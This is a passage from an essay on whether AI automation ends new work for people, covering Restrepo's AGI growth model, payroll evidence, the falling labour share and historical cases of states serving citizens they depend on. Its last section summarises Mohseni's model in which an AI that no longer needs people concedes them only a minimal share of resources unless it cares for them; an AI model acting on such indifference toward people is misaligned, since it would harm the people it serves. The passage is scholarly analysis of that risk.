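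The record of job titles can't show whether the condition is weakening, because census coders record only jobs that people hold. Choosing which advertisement to show each visitor to a website, in the fraction of a second before the page loads, was a new task in the 1990s, but software has done nearly all of it, so no such job appears in the index. Autor and colleagues say they cannot measure new tasks of this kind. Suppose 1,000 new tasks appear in one decade and 900 go to people, and 9,000 appear in the next decade and 900 again go to people. The index would gain the same number of titles in both decades, although the share of new tasks going to people would have fallen from nine in ten to one in ten. The labour share would eventually reveal the difference, but only after income had shifted away from workers.

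The record also shows that an occupation's past growth can be a poor guide to its future. Between 1940 and 1980, secretaries, typists and stenographers were among the occupations that gained jobs and new titles fastest, so in 1980 it was reasonable to expect office technology to keep creating clerical work. Over the next four decades, these occupations gained few new titles and declined. The workforce as a whole avoided disaster because new work appeared in the professions and, at lower pay, in personal services and health care. The continuity view assumes that some other part of the economy will always provide new work when an occupation declines.

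Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, gives a reason to doubt that new work will keep replacing the work that AI automates. Generative AI automates cognitive tasks, where the creation of new work has been strongest, as Autor and colleagues' figure of 74 per cent for professionals indicates. In Chen's model, the outcome depends on whether AI displaces workers faster than new tasks reinstate them. The labour share can hold steady or rise, settle at a lower level, or collapse. Chen rightly presents the model as a stress test, not a forecast. The collapse results largely from the assumption that each improvement in AI creates fewer new tasks for people than the one before.

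The other half of the condition is that people have to be able to do the new tasks, and automation can affect that too. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models an economy in which beginners learn skills that nobody can write down by working beside experts, and in return do routine work for low pay. When machines take over the routine work, the best experts need fewer beginners. Some beginners then learn from worse experts, and a generation later there is less skill to pass on, even if the number of entry-level jobs has not changed. New tasks that need many workers have the opposite effect, because they give the best experts a reason to take on more beginners. This is a theoretical result, and Ide notes that there is little direct evidence on whom displaced beginners go on to learn from.

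The continuity view rests on an economic mechanism as well as the historical record. If machines put people out of work, their labour gets cheaper, which gives employers a reason to find new uses for it. But the wage at which employers would hire them may be too low to live on. In the twentieth century wages rarely had to fall that far, because there was so much work that no machine could do at any price.

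## Whether AI that can learn any new task ends the creation of work for people

AI that can learn any task from instructions and examples would remove the head start that people have had on new work. When the ten wholesalers let software place their orders, they created the new task of checking whether the software was buying from dangerous factories. The redundant buyers might once have retrained as checkers. But if an AI system can learn the job from the same guidance in a minute, the wholesalers can give it the checking too, and every new copy of the system can already do it.

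This breadth argument is an objection to the assumption in Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model that new tasks suit people better than machines. If a machine is as adaptable as a new recruit, people can keep inventing tasks but have no particular reason to expect to do them themselves. The argument applies whether or not the machine has goals, because it depends only on what the machine can do and what it costs.

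The argument that AI able to learn any new task would end the creation of work for people is incomplete because it leaves out what economists call comparative advantage. A lawyer who types faster than any secretary may still hire one, because an hour spent typing is an hour not spent on legal work. This suggests that people could keep plenty of work even if machines were better at everything, though they wouldn't necessarily keep their share of income.

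### An economy in which machines can do everything

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) describes an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as knowing how to turn computing power, or "compute", into every kind of valuable work. It leaves out machine motives and treats compute as an input, like coal. Restrepo has sat on an economic advisory council at Anthropic since May 2025.

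Either people or computers can do a piece of work. The amount of work of type ω that gets done is

X(ω) = L(ω) + Q(ω)/α(ω),

where L(ω) is the human labour spent on it, Q(ω) is the compute spent on it, and α(ω) is the compute it takes to match one unit of human labour. If no computer can do the work, α(ω) is infinite.

Restrepo assumes that α eventually becomes finite for every kind of work, and that total compute, Q, grows without limit. The first assumption includes the breadth argument, because it also covers tasks that nobody has thought of yet. It covers physical work too, since Restrepo supposes that computers can control machinery and counts the energy this takes as part of compute. Automating a task might still not be worthwhile, if it takes so much compute that a person remains cheaper.

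Restrepo divides work by whether growth depends on it. Work is a bottleneck if keeping its amount fixed would either stop the economy from growing or make the price of that work rise without limit. Producing energy, feeding people and maintaining infrastructure are plausible examples. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing while the amount stays fixed and the price stays reasonable. Restrepo's examples include crafts, hospitality, customer support, judicial work and perhaps academic economics.

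Machines eventually do at least part of every kind of bottleneck work, while people may keep some supplementary work to themselves. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, total output becomes

Y = A(Q + Σ CEU(s) × H(s)).

Here H(s) is the number of people with skill s. CEU(s), or "compute-equivalent units", is the compute needed to replace one of them in the task they can do that requires the most compute. A is the extra output the economy gets from one more unit of compute. If people keep some supplementary work, the formula gains a term for it, but that term is always smaller than what the same people would add at their compute-equivalent value.

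In today's economy, people and computers mostly multiply each other's output, so a better computer makes an accountant's work more valuable. The most important feature of Restrepo's model is that in the long run their outputs only add together, so another data centre does not raise the accountant's pay.

### Why comparative advantage does not protect the labour share

Suppose 100 people make only heating systems. Each system needs a design and an installation, and either takes a person one week. Machines need 1 unit of compute for a design and 10 for an installation, so people have a comparative advantage in installing. The table gives wages as a number of heating systems.

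| Stage | Compute per week | Systems made | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No computers | 0 | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| Machines can only design | 1,200 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Machines can do both | 1,200 | 200 | 91 | 45% |
| Machines can do both | 10,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 9% |
| Machines can do both | 109,000 | 10,000 | 91 | 0.9% |

As long as machines can only design, the number of people available to install limits output. There is far more compute than the designs need, so compute earns nothing and the installers receive all the income. Once machines can also install, keeping the same division of labour would produce 1,200 designs a week but only 100 installations. The owners of the compute do better by using most of it to install alongside people. Output then follows Restrepo's formula with A = 1/11, and the 100 people count as 1,000 units of compute.

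Comparative advantage still operates in the last three rows. Everyone works as an installer, because a person saves ten units of compute by installing and would save only one by designing. But comparative advantage only determines which work people do. It doesn't limit how much of that same work machines do, so the labour share falls towards zero as compute grows.

Wages stay positive because compute always has a price. Each installer frees ten units of compute, which produce 10/11 of a heating system elsewhere, so the installer's wage is worth 10/11 of a heating system. The value of the compute that could replace a worker is also the most that worker can earn. If five chips can do a bookkeeper's work and each chip rents for £2 an hour, no employer will pay a bookkeeper more than £10 an hour. People in supplementary work that nobody automates earn less than this limit because, as Restrepo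 explains it, so many workers are available for these tasks that their pay is too low for automation to be worth the compute.

How abruptly this happens depends on what is scarce. If machines can already do the work but compute is short, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for better AI, the change comes in jumps. Workers whose tasks machines cannot yet do earn a premium, as the installers did, and lose it when a machine learns the last of those tasks. In the table, output doubles at that point and wages fall by 9 per cent.

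Restrepo also shows that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before there was any computing. If they earned less, some of them could set up a zone without AI, produce as people did before computing, and be better off. The argument fails if production also needs land or energy, because the zone would have to outbid data centres for them. Restrepo replies that AI would probably help to expand those supplies, and that wages and rents together would rise in any case, since "we own these other factors just as we own labor". That is true of humanity as a whole, but people who own none of these other factors, like the Highland tenants who owned no land, would not receive the rents.

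In an extension of Restrepo's model, computers also do the scientific work that makes everything else more productive. Output then grows faster than compute, and wages rise instead of standing still. If compute grows by 10 per cent a year and Restrepo's measure of how quickly ideas get harder to find equals 2, technology and wages both grow by 5 per cent a year and output by 15 per cent. This is an almost pure case of relative disempowerment, because people grow richer indefinitely while labour's share of output still falls towards zero.

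### How much compute it would take

Restrepo's formula puts an upper limit on the labour share:

labour share ≤ human compute / (machine compute + human compute),

where human compute is the sum of CEU(s) × H(s). To put numbers on it, Restrepo uses estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations per second. At the lower figure, 8 billion people amount to 8 × 10²⁵. The limit is therefore one half when machines reach 8 × 10²⁵ operations per second, and about 0.8 per cent when they reach 10²⁸. (In Fortune magazine, Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*, gives 10¹⁸ as the power of all human brains combined, but Restrepo's figure is for one brain.)

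The world is still well short of this. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100 processors by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar figure of 17.1 million. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple operations per second, so 20 million can perform about 4 × 10²². Compute capacity grows 2.6 times in a year, according to a November 2026 headline in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that rate, the total at the end of 2026 would be about 10²³, roughly one eight-hundredth of the human figure.

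Seven more years of such growth would close the gap. An error in the chip count would probably change that by no more than about five months, since Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes most of its estimates as accurate to within a factor of about 1.5. Paying for the growth would be harder. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, and chips give about 30 per cent more for the money each year. Growth of 2.6 times a year therefore requires spending to double annually. After seven doublings, it would be $128 trillion a year, more than the world now produces. Either chips would have to get cheaper much faster, or AI would have to enlarge the economy enough to pay for them.

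In *Discussion*, a commentary on Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) direct one of their main criticisms at the assumption of ever-growing compute. Microprocessors improved by 52 per cent a year in the late 1990s but by only 4 per cent a year between 2015 and 2018. AI chips have held up better, but they face the same physical limits. They also cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision could already perform. It found that people would remain cheaper for many of these tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

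The brain comparison may be the weakest part of the calculation, because a machine needn't imitate a brain to do a person's job. A pocket calculator does a clerk's arithmetic with far fewer operations than the clerk's brain uses. If 10¹⁴ operations per second were enough to replace a worker, the limit would fall to one half after two more years of growth at the present rate, while at 10¹⁸ it would take nearly twelve. Better algorithms move the date towards the earlier end of that range. Thompson and colleagues reproduce an estimate that algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 improved language models as much as 22,000 times more compute would have.

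These dates are not forecasts of the labour share. The limit applies only once machines can do all bottleneck work. It is currently above 99 per cent, but the actual labour share is far lower because owners of buildings, patents and ordinary machines also receive part of the income. The calculation does show that the argument depends on a great deal of hardware as well as capable software, and that the hardware is probably years away.

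### What the discussants doubted

Thompson and colleagues also question whether machines could ever do everything. They give the example of athletes, whom no amount of compute would replace because spectators pay to see a person struggle and win. But they concede that this exception may not prevent the automation of the wider economy, because machines only need to do some set of tasks whose expansion lets output grow without limit.

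They also doubt the assumption in Restrepo's production function that doubling compute and labour doubles what people get out of the economy. Rare minerals could prevent this, since extra work can't create more of them. Consumer demand could also prevent it, because people spend more on health care, entertainment and education as they get richer, and can use only so much of some goods. Some people might also come to want work itself as an outlet for creativity, which full automation would take away. These objections weaken the claim that output keeps pace with compute, but they don't show that workers would receive the income from whatever growth remains.

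Thompson and colleagues are less confident than Restrepo that workers would gain. Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, but the economy is already heavily automated. In the heating example, wages end at 91, which is up from 50 in a world without computers but down from 100 at the stage just before. Thompson and colleagues also note that wages have fallen in the past when automation took over the most expert part of a job.

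They also point out that Restrepo's workers are paid exactly what their work adds to output, which depends on markets functioning normally. If the owners of AI firms gained overwhelming political power, they might not pay workers this way. The model therefore predicts a positive wage in competitive markets, but it doesn't guarantee one if an employer or government is strong enough to ignore those markets.

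### Work that might stay with people

Work that customers value because a person does it would last longest. A chess program beat the world champion in 1997, but people still follow human tournaments. If buyers spent 10 per cent of all income on services that only a person could provide, and nearly all of that went on pay, labour's share of income would stay near 10 per cent no matter how much computing power was available.

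Restrepo doubts that such preferences are absolute. Many people, Restrepo suggests, would choose an AI therapist that matched the best human ones, knew the patient perfectly, never tired and was available at any hour, and few parents would deny a sick child the best diagnosis because it came from a machine. This is persuasive where people want a result, such as a cure, but much less so for sport, weddings or a meal cooked by a friend, where the person is part of what people want. Human waiters might even become a status symbol once every cheap restaurant used machines.

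How many jobs this could support depends on how many people each worker can serve. Millions of people can watch the same final, so sport pays a few players very well and employs few others on the field. Mass employment would therefore have to come from personal services such as childcare, where a nanny can look after only a few children. Owners of compute would increasingly be the ones paying for these services. The jobs would provide an income, but the economy could do without them. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, whereas in a world with AGI "we would not be missed".

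The law can reserve work for people, whatever computers are able to do, by allowing only a person to sentence a defendant or sign a company's accounts. But such a rule is better at keeping a person in the position than at keeping them doing the work. A judge who receives finished drafts from software might sign fifty rulings in a day, much as the wholesalers' buyers approved their four hundred orders, so a court that needs a signature on every ruling may need far fewer judges.

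Physical work is holding up well at present. According to Lichtenberg, builders on American data-centre projects earn about $81,800 a year on average, roughly 32 per cent more than builders elsewhere, and some electricians earn $260,000. The averages come from a hiring platform, so they may not represent the whole trade. Lichtenberg compares this high pay to the temporary premium in Restrepo's jagged transition. If the comparison holds, the electricians are like the heating installers before machines learn to install, and their high pay also gives companies a good reason to develop robots that can do the work.

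Finally, compute might be too valuable to spend on minor tasks. Restrepo raises the possibility that it will be used for problems such as fusion energy instead, "leaving large parts of the labor market unchanged". Lichtenberg's headline presents this possibility as a prediction. There is some evidence that compute is scarce now. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for the text that AI models process and produce seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, and Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen by about 30 per cent that year. While the scarcity lasts, it slows automation and raises the ceiling on wages. But in Restrepo's model, work that survives only because compute is more valuable elsewhere pays badly. The ceiling on a receptionist's wage is what the compute needed to do the job could earn elsewhere,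 and the actual wage is lower.

### What payrolls have shown so far

The most detailed American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, tracked a fixed group of firms with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by how much of the work a language model could do or help with. Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment rose by about 6 per cent overall and about 4 per cent in the most exposed group. They found no sign of job losses across the economy.

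Young workers are the exception. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three, while older workers showed no comparable gap. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. In July 2025, this shortfall was 15 per cent.

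About half of the 19 per cent gap reflects growth in less exposed occupations, so it does not represent a job loss of that size. A graduate who gives up on programming and trains as an electrician widens the gap by lowering employment in the more exposed group and raising it in the less exposed one. Total employment in this age group fell by only about 2 per cent, although employment in every older group grew, by up to 11 per cent. Most of the change came from firms hiring fewer young people, and little came from dismissals or resignations. Base pay has not adjusted in the same way.

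Several details point towards AI as a cause of the declines. They are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where people mostly use it to assist their own work. The gap persists when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and computing occupations, and when they account for remote work and exposure to higher interest rates. It also kept widening long after interest rates had peaked.

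In *No Widespread Displacement*, however, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the trends began before generative AI, and that national surveys show smaller gaps. Estimates that allow for each firm's overall changes in hiring point in the same direction but vary with the method. The researchers describe the findings as early indicators and do not claim to have measured AI's causal effect.

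Studies of AI's effect on employment have produced mixed results. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) reports, in a review of the economics of AI, that Humlum and Vestergaard found rapid adoption of chatbots but only small effects on earnings and recorded hours in the first years. Albanesi and colleagues found that European occupations more exposed to AI gained employment before generative AI arrived, mainly in higher-skilled work. Bonfiglioli and colleagues found that AI adoption reduced employment across American local labour markets. The small effects in Humlum and Vestergaard's study are meaningful evidence because chatbots were already widely used. But the study covers people using AI as an assistant, so it provides little evidence about AI that does the whole job.

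Evidence on newly created work is more limited. The clearest case is the building of data centres, and Lichtenberg estimates that America will need roughly 300,000 more electricians over the next decade. Most of this demand, though, is for a long-established trade. In studies of job advertisements that Ruan reviews, employers more exposed to AI stopped asking for some skills and started asking for new ones, and demand for AI skills rose. Advertisements that ask for new skills may still be for existing jobs, so they are better evidence that work is changing than that it is growing.

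The payroll study is also not well suited to detecting new work. Its main sample contains only firms that existed throughout the period, and few with under ten employees, whereas much new work begins in young firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found similar patterns when they let firms enter and leave the sample, but they warn that ADP's clients may not fully reflect new businesses. So far the data show that AI may be displacing beginners from existing tasks. They provide almost no evidence for or against the breadth argument's stronger claim that people won't get the new tasks either.

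### A labour share below one half

Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the United States in the third quarter of 2026. International Business Times, in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (December 2026), reported that 2026 was on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Restrepo's model predicts a falling labour share, so the figure could be taken as a sign that the process has started.

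Most of the fall came before generative AI. The share fell from about 57 per cent in 2000 to about 52 per cent in 2022, and economists have proposed many causes, including earlier automation, weaker unions, imports, and large firms' power to charge high prices. Any of these could also explain the further fall since 2022.

The AI boom can also lower labour's share of income without replacing any workers. When chipmakers earn exceptional profits, total income rises faster than pay. Gross income also includes the money firms set aside for equipment wearing out. AI chips lose their value within a few years, so a country that installs many of them needs to set aside more, which lowers the share that goes to pay. The share counts only employees' pay, so a designer who leaves a salaried job to work freelance lowers it without losing any work.

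These explanations lead to different predictions. If the boom caused the fall, the share should recover when investment slows and competition reduces the chipmakers' profits. If machines are taking over tasks faster than people find new ones, the share should keep falling after the boom ends, and fall most in industries that use AI heavily. One or two quarters of data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and 49.6 per cent is not a special threshold. Even another fall of three points would leave workers with nearly half of national income, far from the last row of the heating table.

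### Following the new tasks

The continuity view and the breadth argument differ on who will do new kinds of work. If the continuity view is right, people should still have years at a new task before machines take it over, whereas if the breadth argument is right, machines will do the task from the start or take it over within months. Fewer jobs in exposed occupations would be consistent with both views, so that evidence would not settle the dispute.

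The decline of the "prompt engineer" job fits the breadth argument. In 2023, companies advertised well-paid posts for people to write instructions for language models. Within about two years, the models understood ordinary requests much better, and few companies still hired for the title. However, one job title is weak evidence, and part of the work moved into other jobs.

A proper test would take the tasks that first appear in, say, 2027 and record who or what does them after one, three and ten years, and at what pay. Existing measures aren't designed for this. The monthly dashboard described in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) tracks employment by age and exposure to AI, so it can show displacement early but can't detect new tasks that people never did.

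New firms offer a rough substitute, because they do much of the economy's new work and have no old staff to protect. Statisticians could compare firms founded since 2025 with firms of the same age and industry from earlier decades, and count how many people each employs per million dollars of sales. If the new firms hire about as many people and pay them about as well, even where AI can already do the work, people are still getting the new tasks. If whole industries grow with almost no staff, and the people they would once have hired can find other work only at lower pay, then new work is no longer absorbing displaced workers as it did in every earlier wave of displacement.

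## Whether institutions serve people because they need them

If whole industries come to grow with almost no staff, the people they would once have hired lose pay and, on the discontinuity view, the main reason that governments and companies have treated them tolerably well. This view combines two causal claims. The first is that institutions treated people better because they depended on their participation, and there is a good deal of evidence for this. The second is that institutions would treat people worse once that dependence ended. This is harder to test, because no state has ever been able to do without most of its people.

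### What people can withhold

Charles I of England dissolved Parliament in 1629 and ruled without it for eleven years. He called it back in 1640 because he needed money for a war against the Scots, and its members refused to approve taxes until he dealt with their complaints. Within a year he had accepted a law requiring Parliament to meet at least once every three years.

Soldiers can withhold obedience, and workers can withhold labour. In the winter of 1917, troops in the Russian capital refused to go on firing at crowds and joined them, and the tsar abdicated within a week. In April 1893, a general strike in Belgium led parliament within days to give every man over 25 a vote, although wealthier and better-educated men got extra votes. A second general strike, in 1902, failed to abolish them.

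Suppose a king collects 100 a year from willing taxpayers but could seize only 30 by force. He gains from any concession that keeps them willing and costs him less than 70. How much of that 70 the taxpayers get depends on how well each side could cope if the taxpayers stopped paying. If better machinery let him seize 95, he would concede no more than 5.

People have often been needed without benefiting from it. Being needed helps them only if they can refuse to cooperate, and it also gives rulers a motive to stop them from refusing. Caribbean sugar planters depended completely on enslaved workers and controlled them by violence. After the Black Death made labour scarce across Europe, wages rose in England, but landlords in much of eastern Europe eventually bound peasants to the land.

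Kulveit and colleagues point out that if automation left citizens living on state payments, the state would gain economic leverage over them. It could withhold payments that households couldn't afford to miss, and those households would have no taxes to withhold in return, as taxpayers can in a tax strike.

### Oil money and democracy

Oil states are the nearest thing to a test of whether governments that need their people less also serve them less. A "rentier state" gets most of its income from a resource such as oil, so it depends less on taxpayers. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013) reviewed the research and found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption.

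*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) argued that such findings don't separate the effect of oil from the effects of everything else that distinguishes oil states. Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil, and a badly governed country may depend on oil because few other industries can grow there. Haber and Menaldo therefore compared each country with itself over time, using data going back to 1800, and found no sign that resources had held democracy back.

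Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that Haber and Menaldo were right only about the years before roughly 1980. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918. Until the late 1960s, a few Western companies kept most of the profit from poorer countries' oil. In the 1970s, governments nationalised their oil industries or forced the companies to accept worse terms, and the money began to reach rulers. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democratic at almost exactly the same rate as other countries. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the producers' rate.

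This timing fits the dependence argument well, because oil frees a ruler from relying on taxpayers only once the money reaches the treasury. Prichard, Salardi and Segal (2018), in *Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy*, reached a similar result with better data on government finances. They found a large effect, which came from changes in government revenue rather than from resource income as such.

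The end of the Cold War, soon after 1980, could also explain the timing, because it helped many countries with little oil become democratic, especially in eastern Europe. Andersen and Ross control for each country's permanent features and for worldwide events in each year, but this can't fully account for an event that affected some regions more than others. Oil money also frees rulers from relying on taxpayers while paying for police and the loyalty of potential rivals. The studies can't easily separate these two effects, although AI might well produce both.

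A more serious limitation is that this research mostly concerns dictatorships that stay dictatorships. The discontinuity view requires that working democracies would deteriorate, and the evidence for that is thinner. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) cites a study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most states became less democratic after they discovered oil, but those that were already fairly democratic avoided this. Norway, the obvious example, had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. But Norway gets only about 30 per cent of its state revenue from oil, and it needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals, army and oil industry. Its example shows that a democracy can manage a windfall, which is easier than staying democratic when the state could run without its citizens.

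Dictators with oil also differ greatly in how well they provide for their people. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share the money when they fear revolt, and Oman's sultan came to power in 1970 during a rebellion. He didn't need his subjects' taxes, but they could still threaten his rule. People therefore have leverage from the harm they can cause as well as from what they supply.

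### Conscription and the vote

In *The Martial Origins of Democracy* (2018), Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues tested whether states give men the vote in return for military service. They studied countries where some men still couldn't vote, from the early nineteenth century onwards, and found 47 occasions when a government extended the vote to poorer men. Without conscription, the chance of an extension in a given year was about 1.5 per cent, in war or peace. With conscription, it was 2.3 per cent in peacetime and 11.9 per cent in wartime.

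If governments had mainly feared armed men coming home, conscription should also have led to wider democratic reforms, especially just after wars. Ingesson and colleagues found no such link. They also found that conscription didn't make votes for women alone more likely, as one would expect if men got the vote in exchange for fighting. With only 47 cases the estimates are rough, but they support the idea of a bargain. The results also show that the bargain was narrow, because men got the vote without wider democratic reforms. In Germany, all men over 25 could vote for the national parliament from 1871, but the chancellor answered to the emperor, not to parliament.

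Britain's reform of 1918 also looks like a reward for service. According to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, it gave the vote even to nineteen-year-old soldiers who had served at the front. But it excluded women under 30, although many of them had worked in munitions factories. In France, far more women took jobs during the war, yet they didn't get the vote until the Second World War. *Caught in the Crossfire*, a study of the French case, argues that mass war extends rights only if it upsets the political balance that had restricted them. Being useful is apparently not enough to win rights when politicians can safely withhold them.

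The end of conscription is more relevant to AI. Britain's last conscripts left the army in 1963, and six years later Parliament extended the vote by lowering the voting age from 21 to 18. The United States ended its draft in 1973 and didn't narrow the franchise. This is evidence against the second part of the claim, since a right that people won because the state needed them as soldiers outlasted that need. The evidence is limited, however, because former conscripts went on working and paying taxes, which gave the state other reasons to keep them content.

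### People whom the economy does not need

Rich democracies spend about 8 per cent of national income on public pensions and about 5 per cent on education. If governments supported people for the sake of future revenue, they would probably spend more on education than on pensions.

Pensioners and children lack economic leverage of their own, but they live among people who have it and who care about them. Workers expect to grow old themselves, and without pensions they would have to support their parents. Pensioners also vote in large numbers. Children have parents who vote, and most children will work one day.

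People born with severe intellectual disabilities are a harder case for the dependence argument. Few of them will hold a paid job, nobody else expects to become one of them, and their relatives are a small share of the electorate. Their care can cost more per year than an average worker earns. Voters in rich democracies still pay for it, and the most natural explanation is that they think it is right.

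The belief that people deserve care even when they are not useful has failed to protect them before. Between early 1940 and August 1941, German officials murdered about 70,000 disabled patients in gas chambers, after years of propaganda about what such people cost the healthy. On 3 August 1941 Clemens August von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, denounced the killings from the pulpit. He asked what would happen to the old, and to soldiers who came home crippled, if the state could kill the unproductive. Three weeks later Hitler ordered a halt to the gassings. Nazi leaders left Galen alone because they feared losing Catholic support during the war. The patients had no leverage of their own and depended on that of Catholics who might be offended on their behalf. Even this protection was weak, because doctors went on killing patients with drugs and starvation until the end of the war.

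Other people's leverage protects groups who have none, but only if those people want to use it that way, and moral belief makes them want to. If AI took away nearly everyone's leverage, the belief might survive, but far fewer people could act on it.

Foreign aid gives a rough idea of how much belief achieves by itself. Poor people in other countries don't pay taxes or vote in the donor countries, and rich governments gave about a third of one per cent of national income in aid in 2024. Some of that served the donors' own interests. Governments would presumably give their own citizens more from belief alone, but a third of one per cent is far below the 8 per cent that goes to pensions.

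### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine apply the research on oil to AI. They argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and because people can threaten the organisations' hold on power. AI that could replace most workers would remove the first reason. Governments and companies would live on income from AI as rentier states live on oil, and would gain little by investing in people. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse. Parents might still prefer human teachers, they write, but the state would no longer profit from paying for schools.

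Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the resource curse it is modelled on. Oil runs out, which gives its owners a reason to develop other industries, and a state needs people to pump the oil and guard the wells. AI would keep improving and could also replace officials and soldiers. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would help people as it did in Oman, because a government with automated surveillance and cheap drones could find and defeat most rebels.

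American federal revenue shows what the change would look like. In 2023 the government collected about $4.4 trillion, including $1.6 trillion from payroll taxes, which fall almost entirely on wages, and $2.2 trillion from personal income tax. Wages are roughly two-thirds of the income on American tax returns. If they bear the same share of the income tax, wages supplied about $3 trillion through the two taxes. If wages, which came to nearly $12 trillion, fell by half and the missing $6 trillion became company profit, that profit would be taxed at the federal rate of 21 per cent.

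| Source of revenue | 2023 | After wages halve |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on wages | $3.0tn (68%) | $1.5tn (36%) |
| Corporate income tax | $0.4tn (9%) | $1.7tn (40%) |
| Everything else | $1.0tn (23%) | $1.0tn (24%) |
| Total | $4.4tn | $4.2tn |

The government would lose only about 6 per cent of its revenue if companies paid the headline rate. They usually pay less, because they can deduct investment and book profits abroad, so the real loss would be bigger, but a government willing to tax profits effectively could replace most of the money. The bigger change would be in who pays. Drago and Laine say the curse is taking hold when a state's revenue looks more like Norway's, 30 per cent of which comes from oil, than like the average rich country's, 11.5 per cent of which came from corporate tax in 2022. In the example, company taxes provide well over 30 per cent of revenue. If most of the new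 profit went to a few dozen AI companies, each could threaten to move its business elsewhere, and ministers would have to take the threat seriously.

But taxpayers in rich countries may have less leverage to lose than the comparison with Charles I suggests. American employers have deducted income tax from wages since 1943, so few workers could refuse to pay it today. Refusal still works occasionally, as it did when millions of people in Britain didn't pay the poll tax in 1990 and the government abandoned it. Usually, though, citizens of a democracy influence taxes by voting, and they would keep their votes even if their wages fell. The intelligence curse argument is therefore more convincing for dictatorships than for democracies, where its strength depends on whether a government that loses an election would still have to leave.

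Roger Myerson, an economist who studies political institutions, divides workers into two groups in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). "Networkers" could do their jobs from home during the pandemic, while "caretakers" had to be physically present. More people became networkers because motors replaced muscles and electric communication made educated minds more useful. Myerson suggests that this literate middle class may have helped democracy to spread. AI competes directly with networkers, so companies and government departments could grow larger while fewer people direct them.

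Myerson warns that this concentration could undermine political institutions unless countries reinforce their local foundations. His earlier work on federalism argued that local office lets politicians prove themselves to voters without a national leader's permission, so there are always credible rivals. Myerson (2025) likewise wrote that strong democracies need roots in local politics throughout the nation. Local caretakers would also keep some leverage for longer than networkers. A strike by refuse collectors disrupts a city within days, and would continue to do so until robots could do the job. But a mayor whose budget comes from a central government that taxes AI companies is in much the same position as the household living on a monthly payment. Local institutions would probably need their own revenue to be an effective counterweight.

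### When the stronger side no longer needs the weaker

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) models this idea mathematically. People and AI divide one unit of resources. The AI gets its full output only if people receive enough to keep supplying labour and infrastructure. Otherwise it gets a fraction θ of that output, so θ measures how well it can manage without people. An AI that doesn't care about people will therefore give them at most 1 − θ, just as the king with 95 in reserve would concede at most 5.

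People are better off than before AI only if they get some minimum share of the resources, x. In the version of the model that Mohseni uses for calculations, x = 1/s, where s is how many times more productive AI has made the resources people hold. If s = 5, people need a fifth of the resources to match their old standard of living. Exchange can provide this as long as θ is below 0.8 and supporting the workforce doesn't take more than 1 − θ. Above 0.8, no deal benefits both sides. The AI's capability affects this limit only through θ.

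People can also threaten to cause damage. If a breakdown in relations would reduce the AI's potential output by a fraction γ, the AI may concede up to 1 − θ + γ. When the AI no longer needs people at all, they keep their old standard of living only if γ is greater than x. Mohseni concludes that people would then depend on the AI's care for them. If the AI's demand for resources has no limit, the care they need approaches perfect alignment as its capability grows.

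All of this assumes that the AI has preferences, which the agentless version rules out. Mohseni answers that if AI remains a tool, the stronger side is whoever controls it, and the question becomes how much those people care about everyone else. The basic result still holds. A government that runs on software, and could keep 95 per cent of its revenue and power without its citizens' cooperation, has little to gain by offering them something in return for it, whether or not the software has preferences.

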